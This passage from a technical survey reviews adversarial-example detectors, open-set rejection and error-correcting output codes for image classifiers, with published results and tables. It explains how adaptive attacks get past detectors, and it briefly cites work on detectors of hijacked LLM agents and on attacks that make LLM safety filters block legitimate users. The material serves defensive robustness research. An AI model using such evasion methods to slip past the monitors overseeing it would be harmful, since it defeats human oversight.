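Slightly more than half of the improvement came from removing softmax so that the one-hot outputs could contradict one another. The code added another 3.5 points. The attacks were standard and not designed to keep the error vector small. The altered images still showed ordinary street scenes, so the test does not measure how well the score detects unknown classes.

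Uncertain pixels in clean images also tend to have large errors, which can cause false alarms. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict how large an error is normal at a given level of confidence, and counted the pixels whose error exceeded the prediction. With another network on the same street scenes, this raised the result from 77.1% to 80.2%. On a different driving dataset, it lowered the result of the network in the table from 70.9% to 64.8%.

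### Open-set recognition

Open-set recognition is the task of labelling inputs from known classes and rejecting everything else. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition. Its example is a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. The classifier labels everything on one side as a dog, including inputs far from any dog in the training data, so it may label a raccoon as a dog.

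Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from the known examples open space. For a classifier f that outputs 1 for "dog" and 0 otherwise, they define the open space risk as

R_O(f) = (volume of open space labelled "dog") / (total volume labelled "dog")

Training then minimises R_O(f) + λ·R_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts. The paper's own method adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that "dog" covers only the slab between them instead of half the space.

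The same idea applies roughly to bit strings. If every string more than one bit from a codeword counts as open space, nearest-codeword decoding in the seven-bit example has an open space risk of 96/128, or 75%. A decoder with a correction radius of 1 has a risk of zero.

Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition* examines classifiers that return the class with the nearest average, which is very similar to choosing the nearest codeword. It warns that applying softmax to the distances can give an input far from every class a probability near 1 for one of them. Suppose two class averages lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the score for each class is minus half the squared distance to its average. An input at 1 gets a probability of 0.62 for the second class. An input at 10 gets more than 0.999, although it resembles neither class.

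If each class's score falls steadily with distance from the known examples, a threshold can provably make the open space risk as small as desired. But a threshold that removes the risk entirely may also reject most new examples of the known classes.

OpenMax, the method in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applies this idea to a trained network. For each class, it averages the logits of the correctly classified training images to get a centre. It then uses the 20 of those images farthest from the centre to estimate how likely an image at any given distance is to be an outlier. When a new image arrives, OpenMax lowers the ten highest logits according to these estimates and transfers the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. It rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is too low.

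Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the network's 1,000 classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes, and 15,000 artificial images that people cannot recognise but networks label with confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than softmax without one. The test excluded adversarial examples, and Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to miss those that make the network mistake one class for a similar one, such as a hammerhead for a great white shark.

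Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks usually succeeded even when the target class was very different from the original. They attacked eight ordinary photographs and tried to turn each into all 999 other classes. When the attack aimed for an extreme logit for the target class, it succeeded in 64.5% to 91.0% of attempts against OpenMax, depending on the photograph, compared with at least 99.3% against softmax. When it aimed for the class centres that OpenMax uses, it succeeded in at least 97.2% of attempts. OpenMax rejected two images of random noise, but the same attack changed them almost invisibly and made OpenMax accept them as a chosen class in about 95% of attempts.

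*LLC* (2021) applied open-set recognition directly to an output code. Its network learned a 20-bit codebook for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so only about one in a thousand of the possible strings is a codeword. An input is treated as unknown unless its bits match a codeword exactly. This test detected unknown inputs almost as accurately as an existing method that needed about 3,000 validation images to set its threshold, while *LLC* needed none. However, exact matching gives up error correction, so an input from a known class is also treated as unknown if even one of its predicted bits is wrong.

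## What detectors assume, and what they do with a suspicious input

A detector computes a score from the image, the network's hidden features or its output, and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is on the normal side of the threshold, the system returns the classifier's answer. Otherwise it rejects the input and returns ⊥. The exact-match test in *LLC* works this way, using the Hamming distance to the nearest codeword as the score and zero as the threshold.

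The threshold determines both the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and the detection rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that it catches. A stricter threshold raises both. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image is simplified, uses only clean images to set its threshold, so that it rejects no more than 5% of them. Most real inputs are clean, so a detector that is accurate overall can still raise too many false alarms to be useful.

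### Three kinds of score

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a second network to recognise attacks. It branches off a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and estimates the probability that an image is adversarial. They first trained the classifier and fixed its weights. Then they made an adversarial version of every training image and trained the second network to tell these from the originals.

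On an equal mix of clean and altered images, where guessing is right half the time, this detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. It did not always generalize to attacks it had not been trained on. Detectors trained on small changes also caught larger ones, but those trained on large changes often missed small ones.

A statistical test can instead compare an image with ordinary training images. Kernel density estimation, one of the tests that Carlini and Wagner examined, uses the features h(x) from the classifier's last hidden layer. If the classifier assigns image x to class t, the test computes

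density(x) = average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²) over the training images s of class t

The constant σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 0.5 contributes 0.78 to the average and one at distance 2 contributes 0.02. The test rejects images with a low density, such as one the classifier labels "dog" whose features are far from those of the training images of dogs.

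The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, but attacks can make an ordinary network confident in a wrong answer. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) therefore trains a network to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes for attacked images.

Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual one-hot labels. For each image in the other half, the program looks for the change δ that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class, because that is what an attacker needs to get past the threshold. With K classes and a perturbation budget of ε, the training target for the altered image is

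target = λ · (one-hot label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰

With ten classes, a change one tenth the size of the budget gives λ ≈ 0.35, so the target is about 0.41 for the true class and 0.07 for each of the others. At half the budget, λ is less than 0.001 and every class has a target of about 0.1.

Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give a confident, correct answer for every change within the perturbation budget, but sets no target for changes outside it, so adversarial examples often lie just outside the budget. Stutz and colleagues expected near-equal class probabilities to extend beyond the budget more easily than confident answers, so that the network would also have low confidence on inputs with larger changes or changes measured in other norms.

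They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a threshold that rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Both networks could reject images. The table gives the error rate among accepted images, using the worst result for each image over several attacks. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm here counts changed pixels.

| Attack and budget | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
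|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, 24 | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| ℓ0, 10 | 72.3% | 23.0% |

Calibrated training did much better on clean images and against attacks in the norms that neither network had trained on, but slightly worse against ℓ∞ attacks, including larger ones.

Stronger attacks widened the ℓ∞ gap between calibrated training and ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, aimed attacks at each wrong class in turn with a budget of 8/255. Under Tramèr's scoring, which counts rejecting an altered image as a success, calibrated training scored 27.7% on CIFAR-10 and adversarial training scored 50.0%. They tested only ℓ∞ attacks, so calibrated training may still have an advantage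 against other norms.

### What detection relies on

Detection does not need the closed-set assumption, because ⊥ can be a good answer for an input that belongs to no class. It does assume that bad inputs differ from normal ones in a way the score can measure, and that the system's users will accept refusals.

A trace may come from the dataset or the attack rather than from a property that adversarial examples share. In MNIST, for example, the pixels around the edge of a digit are almost always exactly zero, while typical attacks make some of them slightly positive. One detector was based on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns. Certain rare patterns had much larger weights in attacked digits than in clean ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the edge pixels. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST an attacker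 can avoid detection by keeping the weights of the rare patterns unchanged.

A trace in the hidden features is also specific to one classifier. As Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) point out in *GraphRectify*, replacing the classifier changes the features the detector uses, so the old detector may no longer work.

### Altered inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can rightly accept an altered photograph of a cat, because cats are a known class. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested nine such detectors on CIFAR-10 images that PGD had changed by at most 1/255 to fool the classifier. With thresholds that rejected 5% of clean images, the detectors rejected only 4.0% to 13.0% of the attacked ones.

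The same split appears in the tests by Stutz and colleagues. One detector measures how far an image's features are from the average for each class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. It accepted only 2.4% of random-noise images, even after an attacker had altered them to get past it. But when the attacker altered CIFAR-10 photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the error rate among accepted images was 94.1%.

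A tampering detector can make the opposite error and accept an unaltered input for which the classifier has no correct answer. A photograph of a mailbox given to a traffic-sign classifier, for example, contains no perturbation to find. Adversarial training does not solve this problem. In tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a confidence threshold accepted 67.0% of unaltered images from other datasets, compared with 51.7% for an ordinary network.

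An attacker can also alter an unfamiliar image to make it look familiar. Without an attack, the best detector accepted 4.2% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. When the attacker could change both kinds of image by up to 1/255, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 99.0% of unfamiliar ones.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, using the targeted ℓ2 version of their own attack. They considered three attackers: one who knew nothing about the detector, one who had full access to its weights, and one who knew how the defender trained it but not its weights.

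Several detectors failed even when the attacker did not know about them. The detector network designed by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images. Kernel density did not work at all on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than their originals.

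For the attacker with full access, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one system. They added an output for "rejected" to the classifier's N logits:

G_{N+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_j(x)

Here Z_j(x) is the logit for class j, and D(x) is the detector's raw output, which is positive when it flags the image. If the highest logit is positive, the new output exceeds every logit when the detector flags the image and falls below the highest one when it doesn't. The attack can therefore treat "rejected" as one more class to avoid while searching for an image that the system assigns to the target class.

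The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the change the attacker needed with and without each detector. The dropout detector runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and rejects an image if the output varies too much.

| Detector | Data | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second classifier on the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
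| Second classifier on hidden features | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

People might begin to notice the larger changes to MNIST images, but the changes to CIFAR-10 images remained invisible. Overall, Carlini and Wagner found that five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

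Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector made it look far stronger than it was. The detector still caught 60% of the attacked images, because its score gave the attack a poorly scaled loss to follow. They then chose several random versions of the network, kept them fixed, and searched for a single change to the image that fooled all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 the change had to be about five times as large as without the detector. They called it the only one of the ten detectors they tested that was not completely broken.

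Hiding the detector's weights helped little. An attacker with half the training data could build a substitute and use it to fool the extra-class detector 98% of the time. The changes to the input were only 4% larger than those needed for the same kind of attack on an undefended network.

### Detectors trained against adaptive attacks

Metzen and colleagues had already tried an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. The detector's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the classifier's stayed below 30%. When they trained the detector against this attack, it was more than 70% accurate on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

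In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) developed this approach further. An ordinary classifier gives the answer, and a second network, the verifier, checks it. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, PGD searches for changes that push the classifier towards a wrong class and also make the verifier miss the true class. The verifier then learns to label these images correctly. At test time, the score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer, so the system rejects answers to which the verifier gives a low probability.

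Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked this detector and four simpler ones, aiming each attack at the score the detector used. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the thresholds rejected about 5% of clean images. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs of ten kinds of object. Energy is a score computed from all the logits.

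| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Confidence threshold | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance from class features | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Simple classifier on hidden features | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

The improvement comes from training against the attack. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the share of attacks that got through from 53.8% to 99.8%. Another part of the training was meant to make the attacked images resemble the target class in their hidden features, but removing it lowered the share that got through from 57.2% to 51.1%.

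An ℓ2 attack got past the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. Its distance budget of 3.0 was large, since changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of only about 1.7, but the result suggests that training against attacks in one norm does not protect well against attacks in another.

Even the ℓ∞ result is weak compared with ordinary adversarial training. The best small network of the same type on RobustBench, a ResNet-18 trained without additional images, misclassifies 47.5% of attacked images at this budget, without rejecting any. The verifier lets through 57.2% of successful attacks, even though those attacks had to produce a chosen class, which is harder than causing any error. The verifier's advantage is on clean images, where the classifier it protects is 93.0% accurate before the verifier rejects about 5% of them.

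Some detectors instead look for signs of an attack across a series of inputs. A black-box attacker often has to send many similar images, so the system can compare each query with earlier ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack got past its detector only by adding a lot of noise. But an attacker who has the classifier's weights can prepare the image privately and send it once, so there is no series to detect.

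*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no defence yet combines practical robustness with provable guarantees and the ability to scale.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose an attacker has altered one input in every 1,000, and the detector rejects 5% of clean inputs. Even if it catches every attack, it rejects about 50 clean inputs for each altered one, so only about 2% of the inputs it rejects are attacks.

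In general, if a share p of the inputs is attacked,

share of alarms that are true = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

where TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false-positive rate. For half the alarms to be true when p is 1 in 1,000, a detector that catches every attack must reject no more than about 0.1% of clean inputs.

Real detectors also miss attacks. On CIFAR-10, the verifier catches about 43% of successful attacks and rejects 5.55% of clean images, which means about 130 false alarms for each attack it catches. With a stricter limit of 1% on false positives, it catches only 21.5% of attacks and still raises about 46 false alarms for each one.

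Computer security faced this problem earlier. In a 2000 paper, Stefan Axelsson argued that detecting intruders requires a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022) revisits that paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and finds that people still misjudge how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

Standard tests can hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false in real use, because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for example, aims for a false-positive rate of 2% and tests on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. At that rate, if a detector caught every attack, 98% of its alarms would be correct in the test, but only about 5% would be correct if one input in 1,000 were attacked.

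*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in detectors that look for AI agents an attacker has taken over. One detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case 87.9% of the time. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one when 2% of cases were attacks, and about 250 when 0.1% were. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of difficult ones, so the number of false alarms also depends on how difficult the harmless cases are.

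### When refusing is safe

Refusing is safe when a person or another system can take over in time and has the capacity to handle the false alarms. Metzen and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that asks a person to check someone's identity when it suspects an attack. An honest user who is wrongly refused then has a short wait. With a false-positive rate of 5%, though, staff would have to check 50 of every 1,000 honest users.

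Chen, Raghuram and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that rejects a speed-limit sign may be unable to determine how fast to drive, and may need a person to step in. If the sign was only slightly altered and the classifier could still have labelled it correctly, rejecting it causes a problem that the attack alone would not have caused.

An attacker may want the detector to reject an input. Chen, Li and colleagues describe a small change to a stop sign that makes the detector reject it, so the car does not take the correct action. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates similar attacks on language models, which make a safety filter block legitimate users' requests.

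Confidence-calibrated training is especially vulnerable to this kind of attack because it trains the network to give lower confidence after very small changes to the input. On MNIST, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues found that a change of at most 0.02 could cause a rejection for 99.3% of test images. The same network scored 75.5% at a budget of 0.4 under Tramèr's scoring, which counts all those rejections as successes.

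They therefore proposed penalising refusals. In one version, refusing an image counts as the same loss as misclassifying it if the change to the image is no more than a chosen fraction of the budget, and as no loss if the change is larger. The table gives the average loss on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

| Method | Refusing altered images is free | Refusing changes up to 5% of the budget is an error |
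|---|---|---|
| Confidence-calibrated training | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Adversarial training with a consistency check | 0.433 | 0.433 |

A loss of 1.000 means that the attacker can cause an error or a penalised refusal on every image. But five per cent of this budget is less than one step in a pixel's value, so an ordinary image file could not store such a change. This limitation does not apply to the MNIST result, because 0.02 is about five steps.

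Chen, Raghuram and colleagues proposed the consistency check, which runs a short PGD attack on every incoming image and rejects the image if a very small change alters the predicted class. An attacker who wants the image rejected must therefore move it close to a decision boundary, which is difficult with a tiny change when adversarial training has kept the boundary far away.

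## Codes that correct small errors and reject the rest

An output code can both correct and reject if its decoder uses a correction radius t. The decoder returns a class only when the predicted string is within t bits of that class's codeword, and otherwise returns ⊥, meaning no label. A slightly altered picture can therefore still get its correct label.

### Choosing the correction radius

Suppose the decoder should correct up to t wrong bits, and should never return a wrong class when up to s bits are wrong, where s is at least t. A code with minimum distance d guarantees both only if

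t + s ≤ d − 1

If s wrong bits could bring the output within t bits of a wrong codeword, that codeword would be at most s + t bits from the right one, which is impossible when s + t is less than d. The guarantee fails when s + t equals d. If two codewords are exactly d bits apart, flipping s of the bits in which they differ leaves the output t bits from the wrong codeword, so the decoder accepts it. Correcting one more bit therefore reduces by one the number of wrong bits that the decoder is guaranteed to reject.

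The seven-bit codebook for aeroplanes, birds, cats and dogs has d = 4, so the designer can choose t = 0 with s = 3 or t = 1 with s = 2. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of an aeroplane, whose codeword is 1010101, so that bits 1, 2 and 5 of the output flip, giving 0110001. A decoder with t = 0 rejects this output, but one with t = 1 finds the codeword for bird, 0110011, one bit away. It changes the sixth bit, which was right, and returns "bird".

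There are 35 ways to flip three bits of the aeroplane codeword. With t = 1, the decoder assigns a wrong class to 12 of them and rejects the other 23. It would therefore usually reject a random triple error, but an attacker can aim for one of the 12. With t = 0, the attacker has to flip all four bits that separate two codewords.

### Reed–Muller networks

Fentham and colleagues built classifiers with this kind of decoder and took their codebooks from Reed–Muller codes. Each codeword in such a code comes from a polynomial in m variables. The variables and coefficients are all 0 or 1, and 1 + 1 counts as 0. The codeword lists the polynomial's value for every setting of the variables, so it has 2^m bits. If r is the highest degree allowed, the minimum distance is 2^(m−r). The code has 2^k codewords, where

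k = C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,r)

is the number of coefficients in the polynomial.

With m = 3 and r = 1, for example, the polynomial z₁ gives 00001111 and z₁ + z₂ gives 00111100. The two strings differ in the four of eight places where z₂ is 1. The difference between two different polynomials of degree 1 is either another polynomial of degree 1, which equals 1 for exactly half the settings, or the constant 1. Any two codewords therefore differ in at least half their bits. For r = 1, the codewords are the rows of a Hadamard matrix and their complements, so these codes are closely related to those Verma and Swami used.

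For ten classes, Fentham and colleagues mainly used m = 4 and r = 1. This gives 32 codewords of 16 bits each, with d = 8, so the decoder can correct up to three bits. Each bit has its own network, which is trained separately and shares no layers with the others. They shuffled the codewords among the classes so that each network learns to recognise about half the classes. An output of 0.5 or more counts as a 1. The decoder first looks for an exact match, then for a codeword within t bits, and rejects the input if it finds neither. Changing t requires no retraining.

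The external rule that Marrocco and colleagues proposed in 2007 combines correction and rejection, because it accepts the nearest codeword only if its distance is below a threshold. They tested the rule on ordinary data, without attacks. Fentham and colleagues later believed that their own method was the first to combine the two.

### What each corrected bit costs

Fentham and colleagues trained the 16 networks on MNIST digits and also tested them on random noise and Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing. The right answer for noise and clothing is ⊥. The table includes the share of noise that the decoder would accept if all 16 output bits were independent coin flips, calculated with the formula from the same paper.

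| Correction radius t | Digits classified correctly | Digits classified wrongly | Noise accepted | Random bits accepted | Clothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.08% | 0.07% | 0.61% | 0.015% | 5.99% |
| 1 | 97.80% | 0.09% | 5.03% | 0.26% | 16.00% |
| 2 | 98.75% | 0.24% | 17.90% | 2.1% | 34.65% |
| 3 | 99.14% | 0.40% | 48.93% | 10.6% | 66.00% |

Correcting three bits raised accuracy on digits by about three percentage points. It also raised the acceptance rate by 48 percentage points for noise and 60 for clothing.

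Correcting the first bit usually helps the most. With a 32-bit code, raising the number of bits corrected, t, from 0 to 1 turned 11.3% of the digits from rejections into answers, almost all of them correct. Raising t from 6 to 7 produced answers for only another 0.33%, and about a third of those were wrong.

At t = 3, the decoder accepted 48.93% of the noise images, compared with 10.6% of random strings. The likely reason is that the bits are not independent, because all 16 networks receive the same image and were trained on the same digits. If a patch of noise has faint features of an 8 that several networks respond to, each tends to output its bit for an 8, which moves the string towards that codeword. Kumoi and colleagues model a similar effect on ordinary inputs, where an error attached to one class affects every bit classifier that involves the class. Dependence between the bits would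 also explain why the gap is proportionally largest at t = 0, where the networks' outputs matched a codeword exactly about 40 times as often as random strings would.

Noise images also resemble one another, so the networks may produce the same few strings repeatedly. The acceptance rate would then depend on whether those strings lie near a codeword. A second set of networks with the same 16-bit code accepted less of the noise at t = 3 (32.86%), although the formula gives 10.6% for both sets. Fentham and colleagues do not report which strings the noise produced, so it isn't clear how much each effect contributes.

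Increasing the minimum distance d does not by itself reduce the amount of noise accepted. A 16-bit code with r = 2 has d = 4, half that of the main code, but at t = 1 it accepted 4.98% of the noise, almost the same as the main code's 5.03%. The formula depends on the number of classes, the number of bits and t, but not on d.

Longer codewords help the system reject inputs that aren't digits. With 32 bits and t = 4, it classified 98.66% of digits correctly and accepted 0.88% of noise and 24.00% of clothing. The 16-bit code was about as accurate on digits at t = 2, but accepted 17.90% of noise and 34.65% of clothing. Fentham and colleagues still preferred 16 bits for MNIST, because the longer code needs twice as many networks.

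Other systems were better at rejecting unfamiliar images. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions on attacked images (confidence-calibrated training) classified 99.46% of digits correctly at a threshold of 0.2. It rejected all the noise and 99.02% of the clothing. The second set of Reed–Muller networks was 99.34% accurate at t = 3 but accepted 51.87% of the clothing.

Fentham and colleagues also tested an ensemble of 16 ordinary classifiers that gave an answer only when all of them agreed. It was 97.27% accurate on digits and accepted 0.22% of the noise and none of the clothing. With t = 0, the second set of Reed–Muller networks was 96.70% accurate and accepted 0.12% of the noise and 3.93% of the clothing. Fentham and colleagues suggest that a network that only has to divide the digits into two groups may rely on simple features that pictures of clothes can also have.

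### Attacks on handwritten characters

The benefit of correction is clearer under a small attack. Fentham and colleagues attacked the second set of MNIST networks with white-box PGD under an ℓ∞ budget. They report the ensemble's results under two rules, one that returns the class with the most votes and one that requires all 16 networks to agree.

| System | Correct, ε = 0.1 | Rejected, ε = 0.1 | Wrong, ε = 0.1 | Correct, ε = 0.3 | Wrong, ε = 0.3 |
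|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, t = 0 | 41.4% | 56.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 41.1% |
| Code, t = 1 | 74.8% | 21.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 64.4% |
| Code, t = 2 | 84.5% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| Code, t = 3 | 89.1% | 3.6% | 7.3% | 2.1% | 88.9% |
| Ensemble, most votes | 76.9% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ensemble, all agree | 50.6% | 39.8% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Calibrated training, threshold 0.3 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% rejected |

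At ε = 0.1, most of the altered digits were still close to the right codeword. Correcting three bits raised the share of correct answers from 41.4% to 89.1% and the share of wrong answers from 2.2% to 7.3%. Calibrated training made no mistakes, but it rejected every image, so somebody would have had to handle them all. Fentham and colleagues therefore recommend calibrated training when no error is acceptable, and the code when a few errors are acceptable and handling rejected inputs is expensive.

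At ε = 0.3, correction barely helped. Even with t = 0, 41.1% of the altered images produced the exact codeword of a wrong class, compared with about 0.01% expected for random 16-bit strings. The adversarially trained network that Verma and Swami used as a baseline classified 92.5% of MNIST images correctly under PGD at the same ε, without rejecting any.

The perfect score for calibrated training is misleading because standard PGD can raise the loss without producing a confident wrong answer, and the threshold can then reject the result. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues searched for confident wrong answers and found them for 72.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. Fentham and colleagues found accepted wrong answers for only 1.0% of CIFAR-10 images, even with a larger budget of 0.05.

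The pattern was similar on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters with 47 classes. Fentham and colleagues used a 32-bit code with d = 16. With t = 7, it was 89.2% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 89.8% for an ensemble of 32 ordinary networks. Under white-box PGD at ε = 0.1, the code classified 62.9% of images correctly and 28.4% wrongly, while the ensemble's majority vote classified 29.4% correctly and 70.6% wrongly. With t = 0, the code misclassified only 5.7% of images under attack, but it rejected almost 28% of unaltered characters.

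### Attacks on colour photographs

CIFAR-10 is harder for the individual bit networks, so the choice of t matters even on unaltered photographs. Each cell shows the share of images the system classified correctly, followed by the share it misclassified. The system rejected the rest.

| System | Unaltered | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, t = 0 | 42.5% / 0.6% | 28.7% / 2.2% | 9.5% / 25.3% |
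| Code, t = 1 | 57.9% / 2.0% | 41.2% / 6.7% | 12.8% / 43.5% |
| Code, t = 2 | 68.3% / 4.5% | 52.4% / 11.3% | 15.6% / 57.2% |
| Code, t = 3 | 77.1% / 10.1% | 64.0% / 20.7% | 18.5% / 68.6% |
| Ensemble, most votes | 79.3% / 20.7% | 54.3% / 45.7% | 1.1% / 98.9% |
| Ensemble, all agree | 39.2% / 1.0% | 23.1% / 6.7% | 0.2% / 85.0% |
| Calibrated training, threshold 0.3 | 75.1% / 21.1% | 0.5% / 7.4% | 0.0% / 1.0% |

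With t = 0, the code rejected about 57% of ordinary photographs. Correcting three bits recovered many of them, but fewer than it would if the bit errors were independent. If all 16 bits were equally accurate and their errors independent, each would have to be right about 94.8% of the time for all of them to be right 42.5% of the time. At most three bits would then be wrong for 99% of photographs, and the decoder would classify all of those correctly. It classified only 77.1% correctly, so the errors must often occur together, even without an attacker.

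Against the weak ℓ2 attack, correction worked much as it had on digits. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, larger than the usual 8/255, most of the answers the classifier gave were wrong for every t. Correcting no errors reduced the share of images given a wrong class from 68.6% to 25.3%, but only 9.5% of images still received the right class.

Fentham and colleagues attacked the code and the ensemble that requires full agreement in different ways, so the code's apparent advantage in the table may partly reflect the attacks. They could follow the ensemble's gradient directly, but they had to use a substitute for part of the code system. A transfer attack avoids this difference because both systems receive the same images, made to fool a separate network.

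In the transfer test with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the ensemble that required agreement gave 16.8% correct and 5.3% wrong answers, while the code with t = 0 gave 16.2% correct and 8.2% wrong. The ensemble did slightly better even though the attacker's network had the same architecture as its members, which should have made it easier to fool. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the code did much better, with 43.5% wrong answers compared with the ensemble's 92.5%. The advantage of giving the networks different tasks seems to depend on the dataset.

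### Does it help if every bit has to agree?

After breaking Verma and Swami's defence, Tramèr and colleagues asked their readers whether the classifier would be more robust if it returned a class only when all the bits matched that class's codeword, and otherwise rejected the input. This change would clearly reduce accuracy.

A decoder with t = 0 follows this rule. When d = 8, an attacker must flip at least eight bits to get a wrong answer, compared with five when t = 3. Nearest-codeword decoding can fail after four flips if it breaks a tie in favour of the wrong codeword.

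The results from Fentham and colleagues suggest that the rule prevents some wrong answers. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, wrong answers fell from 7.3% with t = 3 to 2.2% with the rule. The score rises from 92.7% to 97.8% if rejecting an altered image counts as a success, as in Tramèr's scoring, but falls from 89.1% to 41.4% if only the right class counts.

Most of the apparent gain with t = 0 comes from giving fewer answers, and the answers that remain are only slightly more reliable. At ε = 0.1, about 5% of the accepted answers were wrong with t = 0, compared with 7.6% with t = 3. At ε = 0.3, every accepted answer with t = 0 was wrong.

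The attack also limits what we can conclude from these figures. A decoder that rounds each output to 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, since a tiny change to the image usually leaves the bit string the same. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard workaround in which the attacker runs the real system to get its answer, but uses a smooth approximation of the step without a gradient when computing which way to change the image. Fentham and colleagues similarly trained a neural network to replace the final step, which turns the bit string into a class or a rejection.

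If this substitute imitates the decoder poorly, its gradient can lead the attack in the wrong direction. An untargeted attack may also produce an image that the decoder rejects, because moving the image away from the right class is enough to raise the loss. When Carlini and Wagner attacked detectors, they prevented this by treating rejection as another outcome to avoid.

Some of the results show that the attack missed wrong answers it could have produced. On CIFAR-10 with t = 0, the share of wrong answers was 29.3% at ε = 0.1 but 17.7% at ε = 0.3. On EMNIST it fell from 5.7% to zero. A perfect attack would never produce fewer wrong answers at a larger ε, so the figures for wrong answers are lower bounds.

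Fentham and colleagues also ran the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients, to check for gradient masking. On MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 3, it produced no wrong answers at t = 0, and the system rejected 99.3% of the images. PGD with the same budget produced wrong answers for 19.4%. The Boundary attack looks for the nearest image that no longer gets the right class. If it counts a rejection as success, it can stop after flipping a bit or two, long before the output reaches another codeword. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how well the system resists an attacker who needs it to accept a wrong answer.

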